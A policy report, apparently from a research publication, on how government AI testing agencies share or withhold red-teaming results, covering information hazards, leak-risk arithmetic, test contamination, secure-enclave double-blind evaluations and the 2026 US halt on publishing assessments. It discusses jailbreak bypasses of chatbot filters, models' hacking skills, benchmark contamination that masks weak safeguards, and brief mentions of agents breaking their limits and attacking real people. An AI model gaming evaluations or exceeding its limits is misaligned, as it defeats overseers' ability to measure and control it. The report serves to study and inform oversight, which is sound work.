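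The ranking measures the opinions of a small group of experts, not the effects of sharing. The category they ranked is also broader than the exchange of red-teaming findings. It covers trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons among AI developers, the rest of industry and government. An expert could have ranked it second because they wanted warnings about foreign spies, and have no view on whether CAISI should send UK AISI its transcripts.

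Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security assessments to AI developers and governments. The paper discloses this and says that several of its recommendations could expand Irregular's market, including one for red-teaming specifications, which ranked second in cost-effectiveness. RAND, the research organization where several other authors work, had reviewers with no financial stake look for bias. Information sharing isn't among the recommendations named in the disclosure, so there is less reason to suspect its ranking.

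An open collection of trusted tools, guidance and teaching materials ranked first in cost-effectiveness. This is also a form of sharing, and it is much easier to start because no one has to reveal secrets or decide whom to trust with them.

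## What harm can sharing do?

Sharing a training manual carries almost no risk, but an agency that shares a working attack has to trust every recipient to keep it away from criminals. Sharing can also spoil a test, cause an agency to lose access to a developer's models, or reveal weaknesses in its own government's computers. Agencies can reduce each of these harms, usually by giving up some of the benefit of sharing.

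### Techniques can reach attackers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, used that term for the risk that true information will cause harm, or help someone cause it, if it spreads. Three of his categories fit red-teaming well:

- **Data hazard:** specific details are dangerous, such as a weapon's blueprint or the exact prompts that get past a filter.
- **Idea hazard:** the general idea is dangerous without the details. Knowing that something is possible may be enough for a skilled person to work out the rest.
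- **Attention hazard:** the information is already public, but someone points to it. An attacker has far more options than time to try them, so a warning about one of them narrows the search.

Officials can easily overlook the attention hazard. GAO noted that many of the details its investigators got from chatbots were already on the internet, but a report that picked out the few correct and useful details would still save an attacker a lot of work.

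Secrecy can also draw attention to information. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An agency that publishes a technique and then withdraws it shows people which page to look for, so it's better to decide how much detail to include before publishing.

Bostrom also observes that military research produces information that enemies may later obtain. Similarly, someone could steal a new attack from the red team that invented it, even if the team never shares it. This risk is a reason for the team to protect its own files as carefully as anything it sends out, but not a strong reason to stop red-teaming, because attackers are also searching for new attacks.

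Bostrom lists ways information can do harm but doesn't try to measure how common they are or weigh them against the benefits. He suggests that ignoring the hazard is often the best response. His categories help an official notice a danger but not decide whether to accept it.

### When attackers gain more than defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) propose judging a publication by how much it would help people who want to misuse a technology and how much it would help those trying to stop them.

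A publication helps attackers less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call "counterfactual possession", or if they couldn't use it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A major intelligence service may find a jailbreak by itself, while a novice may not understand a general description of one. But if a tester publishes the exact prompts, the novice only has to copy them.

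Publication helps defenders if it brings more people to work on a solution, a good solution exists, and that solution can spread cheaply. Ordinary software meets these conditions well because a company can write a patch in weeks and send it over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and owners would have had to change the locks building by building.

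Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws. They were thinking mainly of AI that imitates people. Such AI can exploit the habit of trusting a familiar voice, which can't be patched like software. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone.

Their conclusion only partly fits red-teaming, because red-teaming findings differ so much. This table applies their questions to five kinds of finding, and the answers are rough judgments.

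| Finding | Would attackers get it anyway? | Can defenders respond? | Who gains more from wide disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in ordinary software | Often | Yes, usually with a patch | Defenders, once the patch is out |
| A way past a hosted chatbot's filter | Easy methods, yes; hard ones, less often | The developer can reduce the problem for all customers at once | Attackers at first, then perhaps defenders |
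| A way past an open-weight model's refusals | Usually, since users can train the refusals away | Not in copies people already have | Neither gains much |
| A model's skill at hacking | Yes, by trying the model | Yes, by strengthening their own networks | Defenders |
| A correct weapons recipe from a model | Seldom | Hardly at all | Attackers |

A hosted chatbot resembles software in that one company controls the filter, but it resembles the locks in that the weakness is fundamental. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* quotes Anthropic's view that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A developer can make a known technique fail nearly every time, and a variation may still work.

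The harm from sharing a bypass depends partly on what attackers could already do without it. In Anthropic's comparison, weaker models did as well as Fable on Amazon's examples, so an attacker who learned the Fable bypass would have gained almost nothing on those tasks. But the bypass might also have worked on harder tasks that only Fable could do, which the comparison doesn't cover.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, which researchers sometimes make, that publishing is justified because someone else will soon publish the same thing. They suggest asking what the whole field should do. Otherwise, ten agencies could each release a technique because each expected the other nine to do so.

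### How the chance of a leak grows

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about publication, but agencies mostly share with named recipients, so a technique reaches attackers only if someone leaks it. The risk depends on how many people receive the technique.

If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking a technique, the chance that nobody leaks it is 0.98 raised to the power of the number of recipients. The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 10% with five recipients, 33% with twenty, and 64% with fifty.

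Suppose, using an invented figure, that a leak of the full technique before anyone has fixed the weakness would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm is then 100 times the chance of a leak. A precaution can reduce the harm from a leak without making a leak less likely.

| What the agency shares | Harm if it leaks | Expected harm, 1 recipient | 5 recipients | 20 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
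| Full technique, at once | 100 | 2.0 | 9.6 | 33.2 |
| Full technique, after six months without a fix | 50 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 16.6 |
| Full technique, after a fix | 20 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 6.6 |
| Warning without the technique, at once | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Warning without the technique, after a fix | 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

On these numbers, telling twenty agencies after a fix is less risky than telling five before it. Immediately sending all twenty a warning that leaves out the technique is safer still, and slightly less risky than giving one agency the full details.

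A fix makes sharing a technique less harmful only if it covers all the affected models. If a technique works on four companies' chatbots and only one company has repaired its filter, the other three chatbots are still vulnerable. Coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling others, therefore has to reach every affected developer before the agency can consider the harm low.

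Waiting without a fix is a weaker precaution. The table's assumption that half the danger passes in six months is probably optimistic for general techniques, which can work for years. Waiting suits capability findings even less because they become outdated in months. A hospital that hears about a model's hacking skill half a year late may learn little that it can use.

#### Each added recipient helps less

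The benefits of sharing don't grow as steadily as the risk. Suppose the agency best able to use the technique gains 10 units, the next gains 5, the next 2.5, and so on, halving each time. The first three are worth telling even before a fix, because each gains more than the expected harm it adds, which is about 2 units. The fourth gains 1.25 units but adds almost 1.9 units of expected harm, so the sender should stop at three.

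After a fix, each recipient adds only about 0.4 units of expected harm. If the gains stay the same, the sender should tell five agencies, because the fifth gains about 0.6 and the sixth only 0.3. Halving the harm of a leak therefore doesn't justify doubling the list, since the added agencies are the ones that need the information least.

These results depend heavily on the 2% figure, which nobody has measured. If each recipient were ten times less likely to leak the technique, the chance of a leak among all twenty would be only about 4%. The calculation also assumes that leaks are independent. If all twenty recipients stored the technique on one network, a single break-in could expose every copy, and the overall chance of a leak would be lower than 33% for the same 2% each. But recipients also forward what they receive. A list of five agencies can become fifty readers within a week, and the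 sender may never find out.

### Tests lose value when models learn them

Leaked test materials can do harm even if they never reach a criminal. GAO warned in an October 2024 assessment of generative AI that evaluation data can leak into a model's training data.

Evidence of this contamination is fairly strong. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Xu and colleagues that found strong signs of leaked benchmark questions in about half of 31 models. It also cites work by Schaeffer and colleagues showing that contamination inflates scores, and that the effect grows with the amount of contamination and the size of the model. A leak would therefore inflate scores most for the largest models, which are the ones that worry governments most.

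Suppose a model can correctly answer half of the 200 questions on a test. If 40 questions leak and the model memorizes the answers, it gets those 40 right plus about half of the other 160, for a score of about 60%. An official comparing this with last year's 50% would think the model had become more dangerous, when it had only memorized some of the answers.

The error is worse for a safeguard test, because contamination hides a problem instead of exaggerating one. A model that has learned to refuse the test's exact prompts looks safer than it is.

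Developers can also make a score misleading without seeing the test. Trask and colleagues cite a study by Singh and colleagues reporting that one leading lab tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the one that scored highest. Even if all 27 were equally good, luck would typically put the highest score about two standard errors (a measure of chance variation) above their true level. An agency that lets a developer retake a test many times would create the same problem.

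Some tuning is useful. An agency reports a weakness because it wants the developer to train against it. If a developer learns that disguised requests fool its model and trains the model to recognize such requests in general, the test has worked. Tuning is a problem when the developer fixes only the examples it received. A tester can check for this by writing new examples of the same type and seeing whether the model fails on them too.

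Many testers keep some questions private so they can check whether a model has trained on the public ones. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, has a reserve set of safety prompts that no model has ever processed. A model that does much better on the public prompts than on the private ones has probably trained on the public prompts or similar ones. However, outsiders have to trust the agency's description of questions they can't read, and the check stops working if the agency shares those questions widely.

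### Testing without showing the test

Testers can't easily keep a set of test questions private when someone else owns the model. If they send the questions to a developer's servers, the developer could read them. Developers often promise not to store the questions, but an accident could still put them into training data. The developer could instead give testers the model's files, but most won't risk losing their most valuable property. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), existing methods fall short especially in protecting testers' privacy.

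One answer is to run the test in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted even from the company that owns the machine. A test in which neither side sees the other's secrets is called double-blind. It works roughly like this:

1. One side starts an enclave on a cloud computer. The chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything in memory.
2. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software in the enclave, and both sides check that it matches the software they agreed on.
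3. The developer uploads the model and the tester uploads the questions, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews and approves the code that the other wants to run. Either can hide parts of its code, as long as a checking program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, which can't send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to the people both sides chose, and shuts down.

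OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for this kind of work, had already used a related approach outside AI testing. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a project in which researchers studied data on what people watched on the French video platform Dailymotion without seeing the data.

In 2024 OpenMined tried the enclave method with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic, using the old open model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as harmless stand-ins. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that writing and approving the test took about 28 minutes with everyone on one call. The computers needed only 71 seconds of that, and most of the time went to people agreeing on what to run. A real test negotiated by two organizations' lawyers would presumably take far longer.

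CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the two will study how to test AI when the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential, for reasons such as national security. The announcement doesn't report any completed tests.

The method has since worked on a commercial model. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (August 2026) that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts from the MLCommons reserve set, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

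#### What the pilots leave open

Running the model using only open-source code would have taken Google a large engineering effort, so some of the code could not be inspected. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's own services also signed and checked the enclave's fingerprint.

The protection assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker won't work together against the user. In the pilot, Google was the cloud company and owned the model under test. This weakened the guarantee considerably, because the testers still had to trust the developer to some extent. Another company's cloud would have been a better choice, as in the 2024 trial, which ran on Microsoft's.

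The pilot also used a single graphics processor, while the largest models need many linked together. Enclaves reduce speed by less than 5%, according to Trask and colleagues, but connecting many of them creates new places where information could leak.

Enclaves suit fixed lists of questions better than red-teaming by people. A human attacker changes approach after reading each reply, which is awkward if both sides must approve new code. An automated attacker inside the enclave might work if the developer agreed to run it.

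The developer also has to learn enough to fix what failed. If the testers keep every prompt secret, the developer knows that its model gave 30 bad answers but not which prompts led to them. The testers could send new examples of the same weaknesses and save the originals for next year. Enclaves protect the questions and the model, but a tester could still leak a technique afterwards, so the other precautions are still needed.

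### Developers may withhold access

A developer that gives an agency early access to a model risks having the agency tell others what it finds. If CAISI told three agencies about a failure and one of them banned the product from its offices before the developer could fix the problem, the developer might give CAISI less time with its next model. Access is voluntary in both the US and the UK, so neither CAISI nor UK AISI could require more.

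The June 2026 restrictions, which took Fable offline for more than two weeks, gave other developers a strong reason to worry about the damage a finding can do once it reaches officials. The finding that led to the restrictions came from a company, so CAISI hadn't passed on something it had promised to keep private.

Cooperation didn't protect Anthropic in an earlier dispute either. According to CIO Dive, the Pentagon formally designated the company a security risk in March 2026, when it was already a CAISI partner. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) attributes that dispute to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The designation had nothing to do with a test result, so it is weak evidence about the danger of sharing one.

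So far American developers have given more access. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that three more companies signed agreements with CAISI in May, two months after the designation. Anthropic promised the government earlier access after its models came back. One possible reason, according to Nick Patience, an analyst at The Futurum Group, is that an agreement helps a developer sell its products, because buyers may see it as political insurance.

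Those are good reasons to sign an agreement, but a developer can sign one and still give testers a week of access instead of a month. The number of agreements doesn't show whether this happens. American companies may find it easier to refuse Britain because it has less to offer them. Nobody has publicly linked Anthropic's reported decision to withhold a model from UK AISI to worries about sharing, but if such worries grew, a tester with little leverage would be the first to lose access.

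Agencies could reduce the risk by agreeing with each developer before the test who will receive which findings, and by giving the developer a chance to respond before others act. They would still need exceptions for urgent dangers. In June the Commerce Department didn't explain the bypass in its letter to Anthropic, and the omission probably frightened developers more than the sharing itself did.

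### A remark about classified systems

Red-teaming can also reveal a government's own weaknesses. In 2026, American intelligence agencies used Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills, to test their classified computer systems, and the public learned of the tests through one sentence.

On June 11, Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate banking hearing that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026), Warner was arguing that the government should require tests of advanced models before release.

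The quotation spread without that argument, and some people took it to mean that an AI had broken into the NSA from outside. Ten days later Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of *The Economist*, clarified the remark on X. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, he had quoted Warner accurately, but the quotation was then repeated without its context. The agencies had authorized the attack on their own networks.

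The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* reported that an unnamed US official said on June 23 that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, but TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* reported that the NSA had confirmed the finding.

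#### What the partial disclosure cost

Warner gave the public only headline-level detail, leaving out who was attacking, what "broke into" meant, and how many systems "almost all" referred to. Even the Associated Press account omits how much access the model had at the start. That matters a lot because such networks are usually cut off from the internet, and a model that starts inside one is already past the hardest barrier.

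Foreign spies learned that an AI model could quickly find flaws in American classified systems, and the official's correction confirmed that the flaws existed. This is an attention hazard, since it encourages spies to try their own models on similar targets. The damage was probably small, because Mythos's hacking ability had been public for months and any competent spy would assume that such systems have flaws. Nobody has reported an attack that followed from the remark.

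Defenders learned even less, since a network manager at a bank couldn't tell from Warner's sentence which kind of system was weak or what to change. The disclosure therefore did some of the harm that sharing a finding can do, with hardly any security benefit apart from its effect on the debate about testing. It also left a false impression, which an official who wouldn't be named corrected twelve days later.

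Bostrom suggests that when the danger comes from partial information, the best response may be more information. Here, more technical detail would have been reckless, but the NSA could easily have added context. It could have given Warner two sentences he was free to repeat, saying that the agencies had run an authorized test on their own systems and that the model had quickly found flaws, which they were repairing. That would have supported his case for testing without suggesting a break-in. Officials who brief a legislator in private should write the public version first, because the legislator is likely to repeat part of the briefing in public.

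### Rivalry and embarrassment

A finding about a company's model is also useful to its competitors, which Bostrom calls a competitiveness hazard. Some findings are therefore hard to judge, because the finder may gain from them. Jacobs, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, reports that Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and could add another $20 billion. Amazon therefore stood to lose money from Anthropic's troubles, which makes its warning about Fable more believable. If a direct competitor with no such stake had given the warning, officials would have had more reason to check its motives as well as its evidence.

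Governments also have an interest in the success of their own countries' AI companies. The aims that NIST lists for CAISI include shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI and tracking competition with China. French officials who found a serious weakness in a French company's model might hesitate to tell an office whose mission includes helping that company's American competitors. American officials might likewise hesitate to share a weakness in an American model with a government that has its own company to promote.

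Running the same tests on several countries' models, including the tester's own, would make such findings easier to trust. Two governments could also start with models both can test, so neither has to rely on the other's word. This wouldn't remove the rivalry or help with unreleased models, where a government's knowledge is most valuable and hardest to check.

Fear of embarrassment can also make testers less candid. Bostrom cites a study which found that members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voiced less dissent after the committee began publishing detailed transcripts, and that the quality of debate seemed to fall. Red teams could react the same way. A tester who expects six agencies to read every note may leave out the fact that nobody tested the model in Arabic, which might be the most useful information in the file. To avoid this, the team could keep its working notes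 private and share a finished report that must include a section on what the team didn't test.

The people who judge these harms also have interests at stake. Bostrom quotes an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, so it's unsurprising that they see publication as a danger to national security. Some results are too dangerous to share, but when officials say so, it's fair to ask which attackers would gain and what the result would let them do that they can't do already.

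## What happens when results are kept from the public?

Twice since 2024, American officials have kept red-teaming results from the public. The report on a 2024 exercise that NIST ran with outside volunteers was never released, and in June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Britain's institute kept publishing over the same months, which allows a rough comparison.

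### The report on the 2024 exercise

In October 2024, about 40 people spent two days attacking AI systems at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and computer security in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public tests of AI. According to The Decoder's summary of an August 2025 WIRED story, the testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, but the results stayed unpublished, reportedly for political reasons.

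In the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant wrote that the team's report on its attacks had never been published. The participant mentioned that this was in January 2025 and told readers to draw their own conclusions. Donald Trump returned to office that month.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) almost certainly describes the same exercise, though it calls the agency only "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". The exercise in the paper took place at the same conference with the same nonprofit, and one of its aims was to try out NIST's framework for the risks of generative AI. The accounts differ in two details. The Decoder counts the event as part of ARIA, a NIST program for assessing AI's effects, while the paper describes ARIA's exercise as an earlier online contest. The paper also reports that the organizers chose the red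 team from the contest's 30 best scorers, while The Decoder gives a figure of 40, which may include staff or people who joined at the conference.

The paper describes the design but doesn't give the number of failures. Any adult living in the United States could enter the online contest, and 457 people did. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser to make factual errors, and a film guide to reveal spoilers. The team in Arlington then attacked office software from four companies that had applied to take part, including tools that made videos from written descriptions and tools that answered questions about a customer's documents. The testers split into two groups, looked for failures in six categories of risk, and judged whether the categories were useful to a red team.

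The 139 failures average about three and a half per person, but the count doesn't show how serious they were. Getting a video tool to make something tasteless would count as one failure, and so would getting a document assistant to leak a stranger's medical records.

The security case for keeping NIST's report secret is weak. The companies had volunteered and could have fixed their products before publication. About 40 volunteers already knew the techniques. Participants also complained that the risk categories were vague, and sharing such lessons about good practice carries little risk. NIST could have published the complaints and withheld the attacks.

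The evidence of a political motive for withholding the report is mostly its timing. A report can stall after a change of president without anyone ordering it, or because a company objects to a draft. Nothing public seems to show who decided against publishing, or why. The Decoder pointed out that later federal guidelines called for the same kind of testing, which makes it less likely that the new administration objected to red-teaming itself.

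In the same months, Humane Intelligence ran a similar exercise with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, on cultural bias in nine countries and languages. The paper by Kennedy and colleagues names that agency, has one of its officials as a co-author, and reports that the data helped build new benchmarks. It could not name the American agency, even a year after the American exercise.

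### What CAISI used to publish

Before June 2026, CAISI published guidance for testers, research notes such as its analysis of the Gray Swan competition, and occasionally an assessment of a particular developer's model. These are the assessments that can be dated from NIST's own pages and from press reports:

| Published | Model | Developer's country | Testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | United States | US and UK institutes |
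| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | United States | US and UK institutes |
| September 30, 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | China | CAISI |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | CAISI |
| July 23, 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | China | CAISI and UK AISI |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) was the broadest of the three reports on Chinese models. It compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption, found DeepSeek's behind on all four, and warned about censorship. The next report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading ones.

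CAISI published its last solo assessment more than a month before the halt and its last joint one six weeks after it. Its last public report on a particular American model appears to be the one on o1, from a year and a half earlier. The halt therefore can't have kept much information about American models from the public, because CAISI was hardly publishing any.

#### The Kimi K3 assessment

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released in July during the halt, covers two tests. In one, the model had to write attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

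The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten.

The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. They had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, which ordinary customers can't do. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses. An official who read only that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the leading models would miss this.

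The page names Kimi K3 and another Chinese model but none of the American ones. Why the assessment was published despite the halt isn't public. Possible reasons are that UK AISI could have published it alone, which would have made it pointless for the Americans to withhold it, and that the comparison made American developers look good.

### The instruction to stop

According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the administration put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Trump had signed the order, which covers testing models' hacking skills, a week before the Journal reported the halt on June 9. CAISI continued testing models and working with other agencies.

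According to the Journal's sources, one reason for the halt was that Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security to count for more in judging models. Some officials also saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over the testing. They resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. No one described a particular report that had done harm or was about to. In its reply, the White House praised Cairncross and called the president's AI agenda a "whole-of-government effort", but didn't explain the halt.

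A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed its page on the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI within a week of posting it, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Journal's sources said White House officials had asked for the removal while they finished the order.

Both steps looked temporary in June because they were tied to the order. But the agencies finished the testing framework by the start of August, and in November the Associated Press still found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That is true of its assessments of models, but not of all its work. In October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published their guidance on agents that break their limits. On November 24, NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much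 a model helps its users.

Some results, including findings about safeguards across the industry, now reach the public under a company's name. In October, Scale AI, a firm that sells data and tests to AI developers, released 600 chemistry questions it had built with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models on them. On average, the models got about half the questions right, and they usually answered even when they recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

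### Congress asks for reasons

The Associated Press dates Congress's questions to August, but Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, had already written to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, in June (Budd, 2026). He accepted much of the security argument, praising the NSA's expertise and warning that foreign states might steal American technology or tamper with the data that models learn from. He still asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". One of his reasons was that its reports on DeepSeek's security flaws had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

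On August 3, five Senate Democrats asked for an unclassified account of how the administration decides to limit access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. This would have let officials keep secrets in the annex while still giving the public an explanation.

Ten days later, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, for the specific justification for blocking CAISI's reports. He also asked about Chinese propaganda, citing reports that CAISI's latest evaluations left the subject out. The administration's 2025 AI plan had directed CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". The Kimi K3 assessment covered only hacking,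 which is consistent with the reports Khanna cited.

Khanna asked for an answer by September 1, but no reply appears to have become public. In October, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees NIST, wrote that Lutnick's department hadn't formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her requests covered many subjects, so the department may not be singling out questions about CAISI.

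Lawmakers in the minority can send letters but usually can't compel an answer. Democrats will gain that power in January because they won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming chairs have promised investigations of AI companies and of the White House's ties to the industry. A subpoena could obtain the June instruction, if it exists in writing.

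### The refused documents

The White House has also withheld the rules of its voluntary testing framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, reported on September 15 in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the government had handed over 132 pages, sooner than he expected. He described the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

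Protect Democracy reached an agreement with the government that month. Cairncross's office has since written to the group declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Some of the material may be properly exempt, since the test questions behind the framework are classified and the act also protects officials' discussions before a decision. But companies have to be told what they are joining, so the participating developers must already know much of what the framework contains. Their customers, most of Congress, and any developer still deciding whether to take part do not.

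### What Britain published in the same months

UK AISI never stopped publishing, and much of what it published was about American models. The clearest example is its April report on Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to *UK Government Confirms AI That Completes Corporate Network Attacks Autonomously*, a newsletter summary, the model solved 73% of hacking puzzles written for human experts. A year earlier, no model had solved any of them.

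| June to November 2026 | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | Kimi K3, jointly | Kimi K3, jointly, and a July study of two others |
| Named American models | No assessment of its own | Results on models from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Guidance and methods | Advice on runaway agents; draft on measuring uplift | Software for running tests; advice on safer test environments |
| Its own mistakes | Nothing published | The August report on agents that attacked real people |

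Transformer noted that OpenAI and Anthropic also included British findings, but not CAISI's, in the documents they published with several 2026 models. In June, a customer deciding whether to trust Fable's safeguards could read what the British testers had found but had nothing comparable from the American government, which had also attacked those safeguards.

UK AISI held a lot back too. It doesn't publish working jailbreaks, and it sent its detailed 2025 vulnerability reports only to OpenAI. The Kimi K3 assessment used some private tests and left the American models unnamed. AISI published the findings of its July study of open-weight models without anything an attacker could copy, and warned that they couldn't predict whether such models would match the latest jumps in hacking skill. Outsiders don't know whether it also finished assessments that it never mentioned.

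### The case for silence

Criminals can use a published assessment to choose a model. The Kimi K3 page reported that a model that would soon be available to download could sometimes get through a weakly defended network, and that its safeguards wouldn't block such use. By publishing this, the government did the comparison for the many people who have the skill to run such a model but no time to test a dozen of them.

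Published scores can also reveal a secret threshold. Suppose the NSA counts a model as dangerous above some score on its classified test, and CAISI publishes scores on a similar one. If outsiders learn that a model that scored 70 went through without a review and one that scored 75 didn't, they can guess roughly where the threshold is. A developer could then tune a model to score just below it. Max Fenkell of Scale AI gave a related reason for keeping the chemistry questions private, which is that models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely.

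Beijing also learns from repeated reports on Chinese models. Each one shows what American testers can measure and how far behind they think China is, and gives Chinese developers a list of weaknesses to repair. Fixing a security flaw helps everyone who uses the model, including a Chinese military supplier.

Agencies can do harm in a crisis by contradicting one another in public. In June, officials were deciding whether to restrict Anthropic's models while CAISI, the NSA and the company disagreed about a bypass. If CAISI had published a favorable report one day and the NSA had briefed against it the next, banks and foreign governments wouldn't have known which to believe, and attackers would have learned that a bypass existed before anyone had fixed it. These risks give an administration setting up a new testing process a fair reason to ask every agency to hold its reports for a few weeks.

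Developers may also be more willing to show early models with known problems to testers who don't publish, and testers can do the most good with those models.

These are good reasons to withhold the details of a hacking test and to delay a report while a flaw is unfixed, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold everything. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a Chinese chatbot repeats party slogans. Anyone could download Kimi K3 and find out what it will do, so the July page saved criminals only an evening or two of work. The argument about a crisis stopped applying when the crisis ended on June 30.

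### The case against it

#### Independence

The Associated Press reported that some critics fear officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the AI industry, now that its staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office. No one has reported a case of this. But if CAISI changed an unpublished conclusion under pressure, the public would have no earlier version to compare it with, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence about whether this has happened.

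The industry doesn't seem to have asked for results to be kept from the public. The Journal reported that OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to get more money and responsibility, and told officials it was important to preserve the unit's power. OpenAI may prefer testers it knows to the NSA, which could delay a release. The White House isn't uniformly hostile to CAISI. Kratsios has supported giving it more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). Some people told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring CAISI influence and funding.

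Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as mainly a matter of national security overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. This is probably the critics' strongest point, because the case for secrecy is strongest for weapons and hacking but weak for, say, a chatbot that unfairly turns down loan applicants. If security officials decide what CAISI can say, their rules may cover both kinds of risk.

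The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where the government crashes new cars into walls and publishes the results. Crash tests show how buyers can benefit from comparable public scores, but they are a poor guide to how criminals can benefit. Knowing that an AI filter is weak helps people attack it, which isn't true of a weak car roof and the driver under it.

#### Checking for errors

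Publishing results lets outsiders find mistakes. On its Kimi K3 page, NIST states that the model's overall hacking score rests on a single benchmark and so is less certain than the others. It also gives the number of attempts, so a reader can work out that one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The difference between those rates matters a great deal to a hospital, and a private briefing that described Kimi K3 only as a model that "can occasionally" break into a network would hide it.

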